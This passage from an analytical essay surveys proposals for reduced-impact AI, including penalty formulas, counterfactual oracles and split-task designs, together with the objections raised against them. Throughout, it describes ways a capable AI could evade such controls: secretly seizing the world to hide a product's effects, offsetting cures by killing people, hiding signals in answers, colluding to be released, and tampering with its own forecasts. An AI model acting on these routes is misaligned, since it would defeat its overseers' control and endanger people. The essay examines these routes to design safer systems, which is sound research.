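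The repaired formula can still miss a small chance of catastrophe. If the investigator could see only which of the four kinds of future had occurred, a plan could raise the probability of a takeover from 0.1% to about 9.5% and still keep the expected likelihood ratio below the threshold of 10. Using the inverse ratio would not help, because its average under the AI's own forecast is never more than 1. More detailed data would make the test stricter, since one AI's takeover would probably look different from another's, but too much detail might also reveal the paperclip.

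### Whose utility functions count

The importance measure is the only one of the four with a direct place for how good or bad a future is. If an AI has low impact, the news that it ran should not matter much to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set of utility functions, each of which gives every possible world a score, and a large set of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. Then

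R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|.

E is the expected score, and the maximum is over every utility function u′ in the set and every collection S of facts.

For example, let u′ be 10 for steady growth, 11 for rapid growth, 5 for a recession and −1,000 for a takeover. If S contains no extra facts, R is 0.01 for the modest plan and 10.1 for the reckless one. The reckless plan's penalty is about a thousand times larger because takeovers are bad, not because they are rare.

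This result depends on which utility functions are in the set. The designers could try to avoid choosing by including every function with scores between 0 and 1. For any plan, the largest change would then come from the function that gives 1 to every future the plan makes likelier and 0 to all the others. R would equal the total probability that the plan moves from some futures to others, which is half the sum of differences. R would be 0.01 for both the modest plan and the reckless one, so treating all possible values equally brings back the measure that ignores severity.

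Armstrong made the general point in the 2019 post *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, using the example of an AI that can do only four things. It can turn on a green, red or blue light, or take a fourth action that its developers can't quite remember, which either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light. Everyone would say that an AI that might start a nuclear war isn't low-impact. But under a utility function that depends only on keeping yellow lights out of that room, the war is the low-impact option. Armstrong calls this utility function stupid, but someone still has to exclude it.

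Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could select utility functions that probably cover whatever people care about or might come to care about, rather than including everything. The designers would add others in case of gaps and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI ran. This requires much less than a full theory of value, because the set can include many things nobody wants and nobody has to specify how to trade them off. But it still requires information about human values, which the designers would have to trust an AI to supply.

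The collections of facts cause a separate problem. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to excuse the accident in which a voter elects Alice because an AI served apricots for breakfast. But S could include the facts that the election is otherwise tied and that this voter will choose Alice after eating apricots. Given those facts, the AI's choice of breakfast decides the election, and R is large for any utility function that depends on who wins. Since the formula takes the maximum over all collections of facts, it would penalise such accidents unless the designers left such facts out.

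In 2012, Armstrong considered comparing the importance of different facts. Normally, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI were about to take over, that order would reverse. Penalizing such reversals would force an AI trying to take over to rely only on facts that were going to be important anyway, and to use them to the right degree. Armstrong thought this could be very powerful, but he had no clear way to measure a fact's importance.

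### Do the variables bring values back in?

In their 2015 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that with enough variables, nobody would need to know which ones mattered. Manfred was already increasingly pessimistic about finding a workable definition of "different" that was simpler than telling the AI not to do what a model of a human would object to. He still put the chance of finding one above 20%.

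Yudkowsky argues that the choice of variables depends on values, because physics doesn't determine which ones matter. One way around this would be to measure physical change directly. He imagines a general measure of distance between outcomes that would work whether the AI represented the world in terms of atoms, quarks or chess moves. R would be the expected distance from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

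Naiff and Goel retell an argument of Armstrong's that seems to rule out any purely physical measure. Suppose an AI's activity slightly unbalances the Earth, so that in a billion years the planets will be noticeably out of position. Killing everyone is a tiny physical change compared with moving that much mass, so the AI might kill everyone if this helped it correct the imbalance.

By 2019, Armstrong had changed his mind about abstract measures, "including my own attempts". Every action is irreversible at the level of particles, so designers have to decide which features of the world are important and how much change in them is small. A robot that breaks a vase also alters the air currents in the room, and only human preferences explain why it should protect the vase. He suspected that choosing the important features was much harder than the rest of the problem.

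Armstrong still thought defining a measure of impact was strictly easier than writing down a complete set of values. People who disagree about politics and morality can agree that a robot should avoid smashing vases and needn't worry about air currents. In Naiff and Goel's blunter example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland had a large impact but disagree about whether it was good.

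They give other reasons why an AI might learn impact more easily than values. An estimate of impact has to be accurate only for small changes, as long as it is clearly high for large ones. Overestimates make the AI less useful, but not dangerous. The variables can also stand in for what people care about. The disappearance of the moon would be a good sign of high impact even if nobody valued the moon for itself.

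Naiff and Goel suggest combining different people's views by counting a change as impactful if anyone considers it so. This avoids having to settle disagreements, but it would let one person who hated yellow lights forbid them. With enough people, the AI might be unable to do anything.

Armstrong's examples show that no measure works for every conceivable utility function. In the comments on the 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that computer scientists often get good results on problems where no method works in every case, and that an AI which had learned sensible concepts would probably never treat a yellow light as a disaster. He thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion. Armstrong answered that he was asking for precisely such a definition of which utility functions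 are reasonable.

Armstrong and Shah may differ less than it seems. Both expect the AI to need some idea of which utility functions are reasonable. Armstrong wants the designers to define it, while Shah expects the AI to pick up most of it by learning about the world.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that existing measures, including penalties on changes in ability, still need some notion of the value of an impact, partly because they otherwise discourage good side effects as well as bad ones. In attainable utility preservation, designers can supply that notion through their choice of auxiliary goals.

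Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the relative reachability paper, raised a related worry in the 2019 discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. In the real world, a penalty based on random goals would mainly protect the air, because most of those goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would not have this problem, but it might fail to notice poisonous gas.

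Krakovna concluded that a measure which is both useful and free of values might be impossible, but she didn't think this mattered much as long as the measure was easier to specify than human values in general. Her example was RLSP, an algorithm that infers what people care about from the current state of the world. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. This gives the AI something like an impact measure without asking people what they care about.

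The researcher Daniel Filan was less hopeful in the same discussion. He suspected that an impact measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge how good the world is. Getting that description might take as much human input as learning values, and once an AI had the description, designers could have it learn the values instead of using an impact measure.

### Evidence that could decide it

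Experiments could test whether many crude variables are enough. Researchers could penalise an agent for changing any variable on a randomly chosen list, then measure the damage to variables not on the list. If the damage fell towards zero as the list grew, and still did so with more capable agents, this would support Armstrong and Levinstein's original hope.

The results are mixed. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, a handful of random goals was enough to prevent side effects, but in SafeLife one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight. These tests are also easier than they look. Armstrong warned that a model's assumptions often conceal the choice of what matters. A gridworld that contains only a robot and a vase, for example, already excludes the air. Krakovna therefore wanted researchers to try the measures in richer worlds, starting with Atari games.

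Manfred's doubt is about how much work measuring impact would save. This could be tested by training one model to judge how large a change is and another to judge whether people would object to it. If both models needed about the same number of human judgements to reach the same low number of missed harms, measuring impact would save no work.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to test because he thinks the choice of variables depends on values but still hopes that "few side effects" has a simple core. If an AI learned to avoid side effects in kitchens and then avoided them in hospitals and power stations without new examples, that would be good evidence for such a core. If it needed new examples for each setting, that would suggest it was learning a list of things people value.

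Naiff and Goel's claim that people agree more about impact than about value would be the easiest to check. Researchers could ask people with opposing politics to rate the same events on how much they changed the world and on whether they improved it, then compare how much the raters disagreed on each question.

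## Does the penalty restrain the AI or give it a reason to control the world?

Even with a good formula for R, an AI could lower its penalty in two ways. It could do less, as the designers want, or it could take further action to push the rest of the world back towards the baseline. A weak AI can only do less, but a very capable one might prefer the second option because it could then finish its task as well. Sceptics argue that a penalty on change would therefore give such an AI a reason to take control of everything.

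### Cancelling butterfly effects

In the 2012 discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky argued that the penalty would give the AI a reason to control the world. Any action disturbs the air, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow into large ones. In an example from Naiff and Goel, lifting a finger changes the weather enough to delay a conception by a few seconds, so a different child is born and history takes another course. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI penalized for every departure from the baseline would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. Giving some variables more weight than others would not help, because the AI would still need enormous power to keep the penalty low.

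He gave the example of an oracle in a box. Researchers ask it whether a certain computer program ever halts, and it answers yes. Somebody sneezes on seeing the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the way that looks most like a hurricane.

Christiano shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but thought this argument against it failed. His first reply was that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1, μ is 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology but small enough for some useful plan that it still scores above 0. Christiano thought this was feasible if the AI's intended effect on the measured variables was very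 small.

This reply is not enough if doing nothing also disturbs every molecule in the atmosphere. Christiano's second reply was that R compares the AI's beliefs about two worlds, not the worlds themselves. Suppose the AI estimates the chance of a hurricane if the electrons in its circuits move one way, and again if they move another way. The weather will differ, but the two estimates will be almost identical.

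### A hurricane as the parity of many events

Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as the parity of a million yes-or-no events. The hurricane happens if an odd number of the events happen, so changing any one event always changes the outcome. This is an extreme butterfly effect, yet you can usually learn almost nothing about the hurricane from knowing whether one event happened.

In a smaller version with 101 events, the AI controls the last one and is 90% confident about each of the others, independently. With one other event, changing the AI's event would move the probability of a hurricane from 10% to 90%, a difference of 0.8. With two others, the probability would move from 18% to 82%, a difference of 0.64, or 0.8². Each further event multiplies the difference by 0.8, so with 100 others it is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion.

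The result depends heavily on how much the AI knows:

| Confidence about each of the other 100 events | Change in the probability of a hurricane |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.0000000002 |
| 99% | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.82 |

wedrifid objected that the sneeze really does prevent the hurricane. The "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in the mind of somebody who doesn't know what will happen. He also corrected a detail: the AI doesn't need nearly perfect information about the other events for its own event to matter, only some information about every one of them. Christiano answered that the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of uncertain events, and that the difference between 2 to the power of minus a billion and zero is pedantic unless the formula treats zero specially.

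wedrifid was right about the physical difference between the two worlds, but Armstrong's R measures the predictable difference, and Christiano was right about that. Real weather isn't a parity function, but Christiano thought his argument only needed hurricanes to be sensitive to many independent inputs. The last row of the table is the exception, though Christiano considered it outlandish for any realistic chaotic system, which has astronomical numbers of such inputs. Even with 99.9% confidence about each event, a million events would make the AI's influence on the forecast vanish.

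It also matters when the AI forms these beliefs. Christiano specified the beliefs the master holds when it chooses a disciple, and this makes a large difference in the Florida case. Suppose a hurricane has a 1% chance of destroying Florida in a given year, and that after enough chaos the weather with the disciple is independent of the weather without it. Before the toss, the master forecasts 1% in both cases, so there is nothing to penalise. A disciple that replaced every hurricane it had prevented would raise the forecast for X=1 to 1.99% (1% from natural hurricanes and 0.99% from replacements). This would increase R, so the master has a reason not to write such a disciple.

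An AI that keeps updating its baseline, however, may become 95% sure that Florida would have been destroyed without it. Its forecasts for the two worlds then differ by 0.95. Doing nothing can't remove that difference, because the AI has already caused the sneeze, but destroying Florida would.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds against a penalty that compares physical worlds, and against one that uses the latest information to work out what would have happened. It doesn't hold against a penalty that the AI calculates from its beliefs before it acts, because the AI doesn't yet know which path the world would have taken and so can't force the world back onto it. Its baseline is a wide spread of possible futures, and steering the world into any one of them would be a large departure from that baseline. The nested design and Armstrong's activation wire both use beliefs fixed in advance, but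 other self-counterfactual designs don't have to.

### When the AI can predict the effect

wedrifid then gave an example without any chaos. Researchers ask the oracle whether a program halts, and somebody has built the program so that the answer proves a theorem. The oracle knows that the program halts. It also knows that the theorem will lead to an advance in applied physics, that the advance will lead to a new way of producing energy, and that each likely result of this is a very different world. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show the researchers how important the question was. The oracle has to minimise its effect on the world, so it does something drastic.

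Yudkowsky congratulated him on the example. The original argument applies again if even one effect is predictable, however well the parity calculation handles the rest. In Yudkowsky's version, the oracle's answer would predictably lead a researcher to end a relationship, so the oracle does everything it can to reunite the couple.

Whether the example works depends on whether the oracle can refuse without consequences. Another reader asked why the oracle wouldn't turn itself off, since using massive resources to restore the world is a huge change. wedrifid answered that turning itself off would also have consequences, because its creators would probably build a different AI that the oracle couldn't control. Armstrong's solution was to define doing nothing as an empty output, and to have a random event sometimes replace the AI's real output with an empty one. If the designers also destroy all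 traces of the AI's reasoning, nobody who sees an empty output can tell whether the AI refused or the random event occurred. People then react the same way to both, so the creators would build the same next AI after a refusal as in the baseline, and refusing has no penalty.

Yudkowsky pointed out a gap in definitions of this kind. An AI that officially does nothing still gives off electromagnetic radiation from its circuits and chooses when its display changes. If the definition of doing nothing leaves these out, the AI can use them to pursue u without penalty. The designers have to block these routes physically, as they must with the master in the nested design.

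If the AI has a safe way to refuse, a predictable effect should make it useless before it makes it dangerous, as Armstrong also expected. In his example, a company that makes safe AIs is about to sell shares to the public and publish its first test result. If the AI can predict how the result will move the Dow Jones share index, and the index is one of the measured variables, every useful output has a large penalty and the AI outputs nothing. He therefore wanted variables too chaotic for anyone to predict the effect of a small change, but which still respond predictably to a large one. For example, the volatility of the index might work better than its average. He called this "a tall order" and worried most that there might be too few such variables to cover every kind of misbehaviour.

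### One hour, a few bits and a shredder

Christiano's defence relied on a much more limited design than Armstrong's. The penalty covers only the world outside a well-insulated box, and only for the next hour. After 30 minutes the designers shred everything in the box except one small piece of memory, which holds the AI's answer. They read the answer once the hour is over. In wedrifid's example, nothing predictable would happen outside the box during that hour, so the AI could give its answer almost without penalty. The answer might still transform physics afterwards, but the AI would have no reason to prevent that.

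Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal was just an AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour, can output only a few bits, and gets blown up afterwards. If so, its safety had nothing to do with measuring impact. He asked for a case where those precautions alone would fail but the full proposal would succeed.

Christiano described an AI whose goal is to maximise the probability of a reward signal within the hour. It might break out of the box and kill everyone to make sure of the signal. Neither the one-hour horizon nor a plan to destroy the box afterwards prevents this, but a penalty on predictable changes outside the box would outweigh the benefit of breaking out. This answers Yudkowsky's question, but Christiano described the proposal as "just a formalization of 'stay in the box'" and said he had continued the debate only to show that butterfly effects weren't an obstacle to it.

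He conceded most of the rest:

- Good physical containment could bring similar benefits in simple cases like this one.
- Designers might not be able to define the hour, the inside of the box or the random event in terms that an AI would interpret correctly.
- The AI could choose its answer maliciously, and he was very sceptical that anyone could prevent this.
- It could send out machines that wait for an hour before taking over the world, though it would be hard to do so without some predictable effect outside the box.
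- Defining a penalty by the AI's own beliefs causes serious problems, and might limit the idea so much that it no longer helps.

Naiff and Goel give a reason to take the last of these seriously. They think an AI would have a stronger incentive to tamper with its own forecasts than with a reward signal, because a distorted model of the world also helps it pursue its real goal.

Christiano also doubted that Armstrong could find a notion of minimised impact that let an AI do useful tasks. By the end, he and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about butterfly effects than about the prospects of reduced-impact AI.

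### Hiding a useful product

Because of the one-hour limit, the AI isn't penalized for anything that happens after people read the answer. Without the limit, a useful product creates a problem even in a world with no chaos, which Vladimir Nesov raised in 2013 in the discussion under *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. A product that people can use changes the future, so the AI is penalized for making it. The AI will then either refuse to make the product, or make it and take control of the world to hide the consequences.

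A commenter in 2012 imagined how the second case might develop. If people had already learned something important from the AI, it would have to stop them from acting on the discovery and overcome their resistance. Armstrong replied that designers would need to hide only the first such AIs, because once these AIs were in general use, one more success or failure would make little difference to society.

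He replied to Nesov that hiding a takeover wouldn't lower R, because the AI would foresee a hidden takeover as clearly as an open one. Nesov answered that this depends on how R is summed.

A made-up example shows how much it depends on that. Suppose that R uses 1,000 variables, and that each variable contributes 1 if the AI's plan changes it completely and 0 if the plan leaves it alone. Selling a new medicine openly would change 400 of them. If the AI made the medicine, took control, and steered the world back towards the baseline, only three variables would still differ, such as the amount of metal in the upper atmosphere. Either plan achieves the goal, so u is 1. R could be the sum of the changes or the largest single change:

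| Plan | Variables changed | Score with the sum, μ = 0.01 | Score with the largest, μ = 2 | Score with the largest, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the medicine openly | 400 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Make it and take control | 3 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.5 |

If the penalty is the sum of the changes, Nesov's argument holds, because taking control removes nearly all of the penalty and has the highest score. If the penalty is the largest change and has a weight of 2, the AI refuses to make the medicine, which is the safe but useless half of Nesov's dilemma. With a weight of 0.5, the two ways of making the medicine both score 0.5, so the penalty no longer affects the choice between them. The AI will then take control if doing so makes success even slightly more certain.

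A large enough weight would also make the AI refuse under the sum. With μ at 0.5, taking control would score −0.5. But no weight would make open production the best choice under either rule, because the penalty for open production is never smaller than the penalty for taking control. The designers would have to exempt the wanted consequences from the penalty.

Armstrong's 2013 formula compares whole futures, not separate variables, so a single certain difference brings the maximum penalty and the formula behaves more like the last two columns. He had explained the reason in 2012 with the example of a guard who learns that every camera shows no intruder except camera 5, which is broken. The guard shouldn't conclude that all is well. Likewise, if 999 variables match and one doesn't, the AI should get the full penalty. His reply to Nesov is therefore correct for his own formula, as long as at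 least one recorded detail would reveal the takeover. If R doesn't record the takeover, the AI's private knowledge of it makes no difference.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and set all the variables to any values it liked. They say the variables have to register the AI's impact before it starts making sweeping changes. In 2012, Armstrong had proposed addressing this by making R the largest deviation at any moment instead of the sum of deviations over time. An AI that seized the world on Monday and restored every variable by Friday would still incur the penalty for Monday.

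One reader noticed that this rule would penalise every useful AI. In a hundred million years the world will look very different because people once used the AI, and the maximum would capture that difference. The reader suggested that effects should count for exponentially less the later they occur. This resembles Christiano's time limit and has the same weakness. If effects lost 63% of their weight each year, a takeover that began after ten years would count for about 0.00005 of one that began today, so a patient AI could avoid almost all of the penalty by waiting.

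### Offsetting, permissiveness and stasis

Yudkowsky's Arbital article describes three kinds of dangerous behaviour that arise from penalising an AI for the expected distance between the world and what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

An impact penalty can give an AI a reason to offset the effects of its own work. An AI that cures cancer would predictably lower the death rate, and it could return the rate to the baseline by killing as many people as it had saved. Agents in gridworlds have shown a mild form of offsetting, but a more capable AI would have far more ways to do it. It might edit people's brains so that they didn't notice its changes. If its work had made an unfriendly AI less likely, it might build machines that create unfriendly AIs at random, to restore the original probability.

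A commenter in 2012 proposed applying the penalty to each of the AI's subgoals instead of to its total effect. The AI could then no longer reduce its penalty by making a large deliberate impact to cancel a large accidental one. The commenter admitted that this would work only if the AI had clearly identifiable subgoals and they stayed identifiable however it modified itself.

Naiff and Goel suggest limiting offsetting to a short period. The AI would plan, say, an hour at a time, and compare each plan with doing nothing from the start of that hour. It would have a reason to reverse changes it made within the hour, but not changes it made last year. They consider old changes the most dangerous to undo, because people may since have made decisions that rely on them. However, the AI would also ignore any damage that appeared after the hour ended.

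Nesting removes only part of the incentive to offset effects. The master prefers a disciple that cures people and then kills the same number over one that only cures them, because the first keeps the forecast for X=1 closer to the forecast for X=0. But the disciple has no penalty of its own, so it will offset only the effects that the master foresaw, whereas an AI that keeps recalculating its baseline would also offset unexpected ones. In Armstrong's thought experiment, the bomb offsets the disciple's effects by destroying the paperclip, so the disciple doesn't have to.

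**Chaotic permissiveness** is the problem that an AI that will move every air molecule anyway can move them somewhere useful for little extra penalty. Arbital's examples are deliberately causing a hurricane and destroying a target with lightning. A measure of physical distance can't distinguish these from ordinary butterfly effects, because the molecules would have ended up in different places in any case. Armstrong's R can distinguish them, because a plan to hit one particular coast raises that coast's chance of a hurricane to nearly 100%.

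Krakovna returned to this problem in 2019, in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. People can't cause butterfly effects on purpose, but an AI might be able to. If the penalty didn't count such effects, the AI could use them to get what it wanted.

The nested design seems more exposed to this than a single AI that forecasts as it goes. In the earlier example of a hurricane that will strike one of a hundred coasts, the disciple could steer it to whichever coast proves most convenient. The master doesn't know which coast that will be, so it forecasts a 1% chance for each, as it would if X came up 0, and R is zero even though the strike is deliberate. The penalty would detect the steering only if the recorded futures also included whatever made that coast convenient, because the hurricane would then coincide with it too often. An AI that calculated R just before steering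 the hurricane would know the target and be penalized. Armstrong's activation wire has the same weakness as the master, because it also relies on information from before the AI started. Fixing the beliefs early prevents the repair that would look like revenge on Florida, but it also hides choices that depend on what the AI learns later.

**Stasis.** The AI might try to hold everything else still. In Arbital's examples, it alters its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had taken the null action, or spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. Under a penalty based on forecasts made in advance, the AI would gain nothing by spreading across galaxies. It can't predict its accidental effects on distant galaxies, so they add nothing to R, while the machinery needed to control those galaxies would add a great deal if R recorded it.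 The AI could still benefit from altering its programmers, because it can predict that they will learn from what it does.

An AI that does several tasks one after another has another reason to keep the world static. If its first task is to paint some cars pink, it could use paint containing tiny machines that quietly build a weather-control system. The first task would still disturb the weather, but later tasks wouldn't, so their penalties would be lower. The AI could also influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

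Nesting removes this incentive if the designers use a new master for each task. Each master's R depends only on its own coin toss, so it gains nothing by reducing the penalty on a later task. Anything an earlier disciple left behind is part of the baseline, because it is there however the new coin lands. A single AI that works through many tasks would need some other reason not to prepare for the next one.

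## Can a reduced-impact AI do useful work?

A useful result changes the world, so a penalty on change discourages it. *Reduced impact AI* gives the example of a comet heading towards Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim it. If an AI gives them the coordinates, whether the planet stays habitable depends on the AI's answer.

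Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving without the AI and a 99% chance with it, and an investigator 50 years later can see only whether anyone is alive. The average likelihood ratio is then about 980, the same as for the takeover in the earlier example. Lowering the weight μ would reduce the penalty for both the rescue and the takeover.

A few tasks avoid the problem. If many paperclips already pass through the AI's room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI can add some without detectable effect, though this doesn't require a superintelligent AI.

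Armstrong and Levinstein try to solve this problem by treating harms and benefits differently. People can't list every harm in advance, but they usually have a fairly clear idea of the result they want, so designers can keep the general penalty and make a specific exception for that result.

### Exempting the message

The simplest exception is an output channel, such as one wire, through which the AI may affect the future without penalty. Let O be the message it sends. The AI now compares a world in which it ran and sent O with a world in which it never ran but O came down the wire anyway:

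P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, O, B).

As before, S is the state of the world in 50 years and B is what was known before the AI started. If O contains the right coordinates, the laser destroys the comet in both worlds. Humanity survives with a probability of 99% in each, so the ratio is 1 and the effects of the answer cancel out, as they did with wedrifid's inert program. If the AI also sends out machines to seize the moon, they exist only in the world where it ran, so the AI is penalized for them.

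This works only if O is possible when the AI is off, because otherwise the second probability is undefined. The designers therefore connect the wire to a source of random messages, such as a noisy gas whose pressure changes generate a message whenever the AI fails to start. The message will nearly always be gibberish, but the small chance that it is O is enough to define the probability.

The researcher Daniel Dewey found a flaw in this. Someone who knew that the starting signal had failed, and then saw a perfect set of coordinates, would conclude that the AI had started some other way, perhaps because a cosmic ray hit a circuit, rather than that the gas had typed them by luck. The baseline would then contain a running AI, so the penalty would no longer count what such an AI does as a change.

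The strength of this objection depends on the length of the message. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting by accident, and would then certainly send O. The gas types any particular 20-bit message about one time in a million, so it is about a thousand times more likely than an accidental start to produce O. If O is 40 bits long, which is only five characters of text, the gas types it about one time in a trillion, and an accidental start is about a thousand times more likely to produce it than the gas.

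Armstrong's fix was to replace O in the baseline with Õ, which means that the gas alone typed the same message. This requires the AI to understand physics well enough to tell the gas from other causes, which the design already assumes. The formulas in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper have a plain O on both sides, so Dewey's objection applies to them again unless the designers restore the fix.

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* doubted that the fix was enough. The gas would type a given 100-byte message about one time in 10²⁴¹. Even if the AI has to assume that the gas typed the message, it may think it more likely that aliens were controlling the gas, or that the world is a simulation, than that the gas typed it by chance. If the AI thought that only its immediate surroundings were real, it might conclude that destroying everything else would have no impact. The commenter suggested asking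 for one bit at a time, since the gas could easily produce a single bit by chance and the AI would have no need for another explanation.

Neither change makes the message itself safe. Another commenter imagined the AI aiming the laser so that a smaller comet hit a city, or hiding a signal in the coordinates for some later AI. Armstrong agreed that the channel was "intrinsically unsafe" and said the method only ensured that no other part of the system was unsafe. Designers have to choose the range of allowed messages themselves, making it wide enough for a useful answer but narrow enough that the AI can't use it for something else.

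One reader asked how this improves on locking the AI in a box with a single wire. Armstrong conceded that there was little difference so far between this design and a really good box. Another commenter gave a better defence, which was that a box becomes less secure as the AI inside gets smarter, while an AI that wants to have a low impact gets better at it. A box may also fail to block the sound and radio waves that computers leak, but a penalty would count them if they had predictable effects. This argument is sound if the penalty measures the right thing, in which case the remaining danger is in the answer the AI gives.

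### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address that remaining danger. They assume the worst case, in which a question-answering AI's strongest goal is to be released and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only if a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer for accuracy. If the answer is not erased, the AI receives zero reward and shuts down before people read it. The AI therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it can be rewarded only for answers that no person reads.

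This works quite well for the comet. People could ask where the comet will be at noon on Tuesday, and a telescope could check an erased answer automatically. But after an erasure, they must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and that answer might be manipulative. An erasure would therefore leave the laser without coordinates, which is a strong reason to make erasures rare.

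The answers also describe what would happen if nobody saw them. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose fortunes depended partly on the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. This inaccuracy is not a drawback when the question is about a danger because, as Holtman observes, people want to act on a warning and so prevent it from coming true.

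The paper's other design restricts the AI to a short list of answers that people consider safe. Repeating the process isn't necessarily a safe way to get a longer answer. Suppose any 5-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but if nobody can check the first half before asking for the second, the two halves might combine into a message that gets both oracles released. Asking for one bit at a time carries the same danger.

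### Conditioning on success

Any sensible message reveals that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein's next idea is that the designers could put something else in the box, such as a person or a chatbot, to send a sensible message if the AI doesn't start. People then couldn't tell from a sensible message whether the AI was on. But the AI could now get the lowest penalty by imitating the chatbot perfectly, in which case people might as well have used the chatbot.

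The exception therefore depends on a later event instead of the message. Suppose people want to get rich from shares. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it doesn't start, a random device picks one. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, people announce that the advice was good (event A). The AI has to keep the world in which it ran and A happened close to the world in which it never ran and A happened.

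Without the AI, A has a probability of 1/1,000. That is unlikely but not bizarre, since somebody who picks stocks at random will occasionally pick the best one. The AI makes A much more probable, and Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump".

A simple calculation shows how the comparison can separate forecasting from cheating. Suppose each of the thousand stocks is equally likely to do best. When a random pick succeeds, the winner could be any of them. The same is true when an honest forecaster succeeds, as far as anyone could tell beforehand, so the penalty is zero. If the AI instead rigs the market in favour of one small company, that company's probability of winning rises from 0.001 to 1, the other 999 probabilities fall to zero, and the absolute differences add up to 1.998 out of a possible 2. If the AI chose which company to favour at random, these probabilities would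 not change, and the penalty would have to come from other traces of the rigging.

The announcement is easier to define than wealth because it is a particular set of words at a particular time. It would be a terrible goal for the AI, which could force people to say the words. But here it is used only to define the baseline, where there is no AI to force anyone, so the announcement means that people had actually become rich. A world in which poor people were forced to make the announcement would look quite different from that baseline.

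The method has two gaps. The first is that the comparison leaves out the worlds in which the advice fails, so nothing the AI does in those worlds counts against it. The designers could close this gap by adding a second comparison for worlds without the announcement. The other gap is harder to close. Success has to be reasonably likely without the AI. Otherwise, the baseline is a world in which something miraculous has happened, and resembling such a world doesn't guarantee safety. A random device might well pick the best of a thousand stocks, but it will practically never type out the design of a new medicine. The method is therefore suited to choosing among options that people already have.

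### Two AIs and a laser

Another proposal splits a task between two AIs so that neither part seems to matter. In the example, an asteroid threatens the Earth, and the AIs provide the coordinates for aiming a laser at it. A chance event X turns on Alice, which gives the x-coordinate, and a chance event Y turns on Bob, which gives the y-coordinate. Alice is designed to send the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact, but it considers only the worlds in which Bob is off. Bob likewise considers only the worlds in which Alice is off.

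Suppose that each coordinate has a thousand possible settings and that a missing one is filled in at random. These are the chances of hitting the asteroid:

| | Alice sends a random x | Alice sends the correct x |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is off | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Bob is on | 0.001 | 1 |

Alice considers only the first row, where the correct coordinate makes a difference of less than 0.001. It sends that coordinate because its goal rewards accuracy and the predicted effect on the world is tiny. Bob does the same, and together they save the planet. Alice can do this even if it is almost certain that Bob is on, because its motivation gives no weight to worlds where Bob is on. The designers make both AIs almost certain to start, so the outcome in the bottom right-hand corner of the table is what normally happens.

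The assumption also removes the motive for collusion that worried Armstrong and O'Rourke. Half of a dangerous message is useless to Alice in a world where the other half never arrives. But an escape would have a large impact with or without Bob, so Alice's penalty still applies to it.

Whether the first row counts as a small change depends on the penalty formula. The sum of the differences is only about 0.002. But the average likelihood ratio is about 2, which exceeds 1 by about ten times as much as the ratio for the reckless plan that made a takeover one percentage point more likely. Finer coordinates don't help, because the chance of a hit with one correct coordinate shrinks more slowly than the chance with none. The designers could avoid this by having the laser fire only if both AIs have sent something. The laser would then never fire with Bob off, so Alice's coordinate would make no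 difference.

A less obvious weakness is that Alice plans for a world in which the asteroid almost certainly hits. If the impact would destroy everything, Alice's penalty ignores any later harm. For example, it would not count the harm from machines timed to start spreading the following year, even though they do start because the asteroid actually misses.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that the scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Alice then has to act as though Bob is off while watching Bob move around. *The president didn't die*, a 2015 post by Armstrong, describes what might follow, using the example of an AI that has to assume that the US president died on 1 April even though the president is alive.

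If the AI refuses to believe the evidence, it must conclude that somebody is covering up the death. Each time it fails to find the conspiracy, the conspiracy seems larger and more powerful. If the AI is shown proof that nobody could fake, it decides that the laws of physics are wrong.

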